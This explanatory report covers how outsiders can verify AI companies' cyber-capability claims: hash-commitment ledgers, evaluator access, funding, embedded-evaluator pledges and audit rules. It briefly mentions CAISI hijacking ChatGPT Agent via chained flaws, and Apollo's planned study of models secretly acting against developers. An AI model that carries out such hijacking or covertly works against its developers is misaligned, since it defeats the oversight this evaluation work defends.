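A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length code. Anthropic uses one called SHA-3-512. Changing a single letter produces an entirely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Anthropic publishes the code for each finding first and the details later, so anyone can run the details through the function and check whether the codes match.

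The ledger reveals each finding in steps:

1. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, it publishes only the code and a commitment date.
2. After it sends the report, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of bug, along with any CVE record.

A match proves that Anthropic had the exact text by the time an outsider first saw or saved the code, but not by the ledger's "date committed", which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the code. Outsiders can solve this by archiving the ledger regularly.

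A match also doesn't show that the flaw is real, serious or new, or that a model found it without help. A false alarm produces as valid a code as a real vulnerability. The ledger is also an incomplete record of the search. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, compared with 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic lists only findings it has reported or plans to report.

A dishonest provider could commit to thousands of guesses and reveal only those that proved right. Anthropic makes this harder by leaving withdrawn entries in the ledger and marking them. Outsiders can therefore count the commitments that Anthropic never revealed, though they can't tell whether it withdrew a false alarm, a duplicate or something embarrassing.

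Commitments would be more useful in a planned replication. A provider could publish a code for its full list of findings in one program, then let an outside team search the same version with the same model. Once the team published a code for its own list, the two sides could compare lists in private. Neither could change its list after seeing the other's, and the comparison wouldn't reveal unpatched flaws to the public.

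### Access to restricted models and private tasks

Government institutes already avoid some of the limits on access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI tests the abilities of OpenAI's models in cybersecurity and other areas. CAISI also examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, and found two new flaws. It first thought that attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time, which a shorter test might have missed.

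These institutes can compare models from several providers, as the joint test of Kimi K3 showed. But a provider that dislikes the terms can refuse or withdraw, and outsiders often can't repeat a government test because the tasks are secret.

Keeping tasks secret protects them from contamination, but readers must then trust the evaluator that the tasks were fair. Private sets can have faults too, as CAISI's version of CVE-Bench did. One remedy is for the evaluator to publish hash commitments for the tasks and scoring rule before the test, then release both when the set is retired. Others could then check the tasks for loopholes, and the evaluator would use new ones for the next test. Testing a closed model can also expose private tasks, since the provider may keep a record of everything sent to the model. The evaluator could require the provider not to store the test traffic, or treat each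 task as used after sending it to a closed model.

### Who pays the tester

Some testers avoid depending on a provider for income. METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it accepted free API credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. This is a weaker conflict of interest than a fee because METR can't spend credits on salaries, but OpenAI could still have made the work impossible by withholding the credits. The same sum would buy about 4,700 full runs of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones at $85 each, and few non-profits could fund many investigations of that size themselves.

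Providers also choose their evaluators. Schneier and Lie called for internationally coordinated frameworks for independent auditing and for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. If a common fund paid for testing and someone other than the provider assigned the tester, no provider could reward a lenient evaluator with more work. Testers would still need the provider's cooperation to access a closed model.

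### The pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. That access could provide much of what the protocol requires, although neither pledge requires comparable cyber results.

Anthropic has given such access to six METR employees, who can use company hardware, office space and internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits, but these exclusions wouldn't prevent METR from repeating a cyber test. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

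Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A replication on those terms would be weak evidence, because readers couldn't know whether Anthropic had blocked an unfavourable result.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these evaluators may receive checkpoints, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. With these, a tester could identify the model version, examine the harness and re-score the logs. But the agreements are for other work. Apollo, for example, will assess whether models could secretly act against their developers' intentions, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring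 during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

Critics say OpenAI gives assessors less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

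For a cyber replication, logs and checkpoints matter more than conversations with employees. Conversations can still help, because an engineer might mention a run that nobody saved. Apollo's terms would make such a remark hard to use. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo will also list for readers the questions it couldn't assess.

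### The White House accord and state rules

Six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) groups the accord's four layers under internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended.

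Such an auditor could give a company a good report without measuring how well its models hack. The accord covers monitoring models' cyber abilities, so an auditor might examine how the company runs its tests. But the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors could therefore approve two companies whose cyber tests use different tasks, budgets and scoring rules. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually include a shared cyber test.

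State rules could make outside checks less dependent on the companies' goodwill. California's registry of AI auditors could help identify who does this work, and Illinois's audits, due from 2028, would make some outside review routine. It is unclear whether either will produce comparable cyber results. A registered auditor still needs access to a model, and an audit of a company's safety procedures can be thorough without including any hacking tasks. For scores to be comparable, the rules would have to specify the tasks, budget and scoring as well as the auditor.
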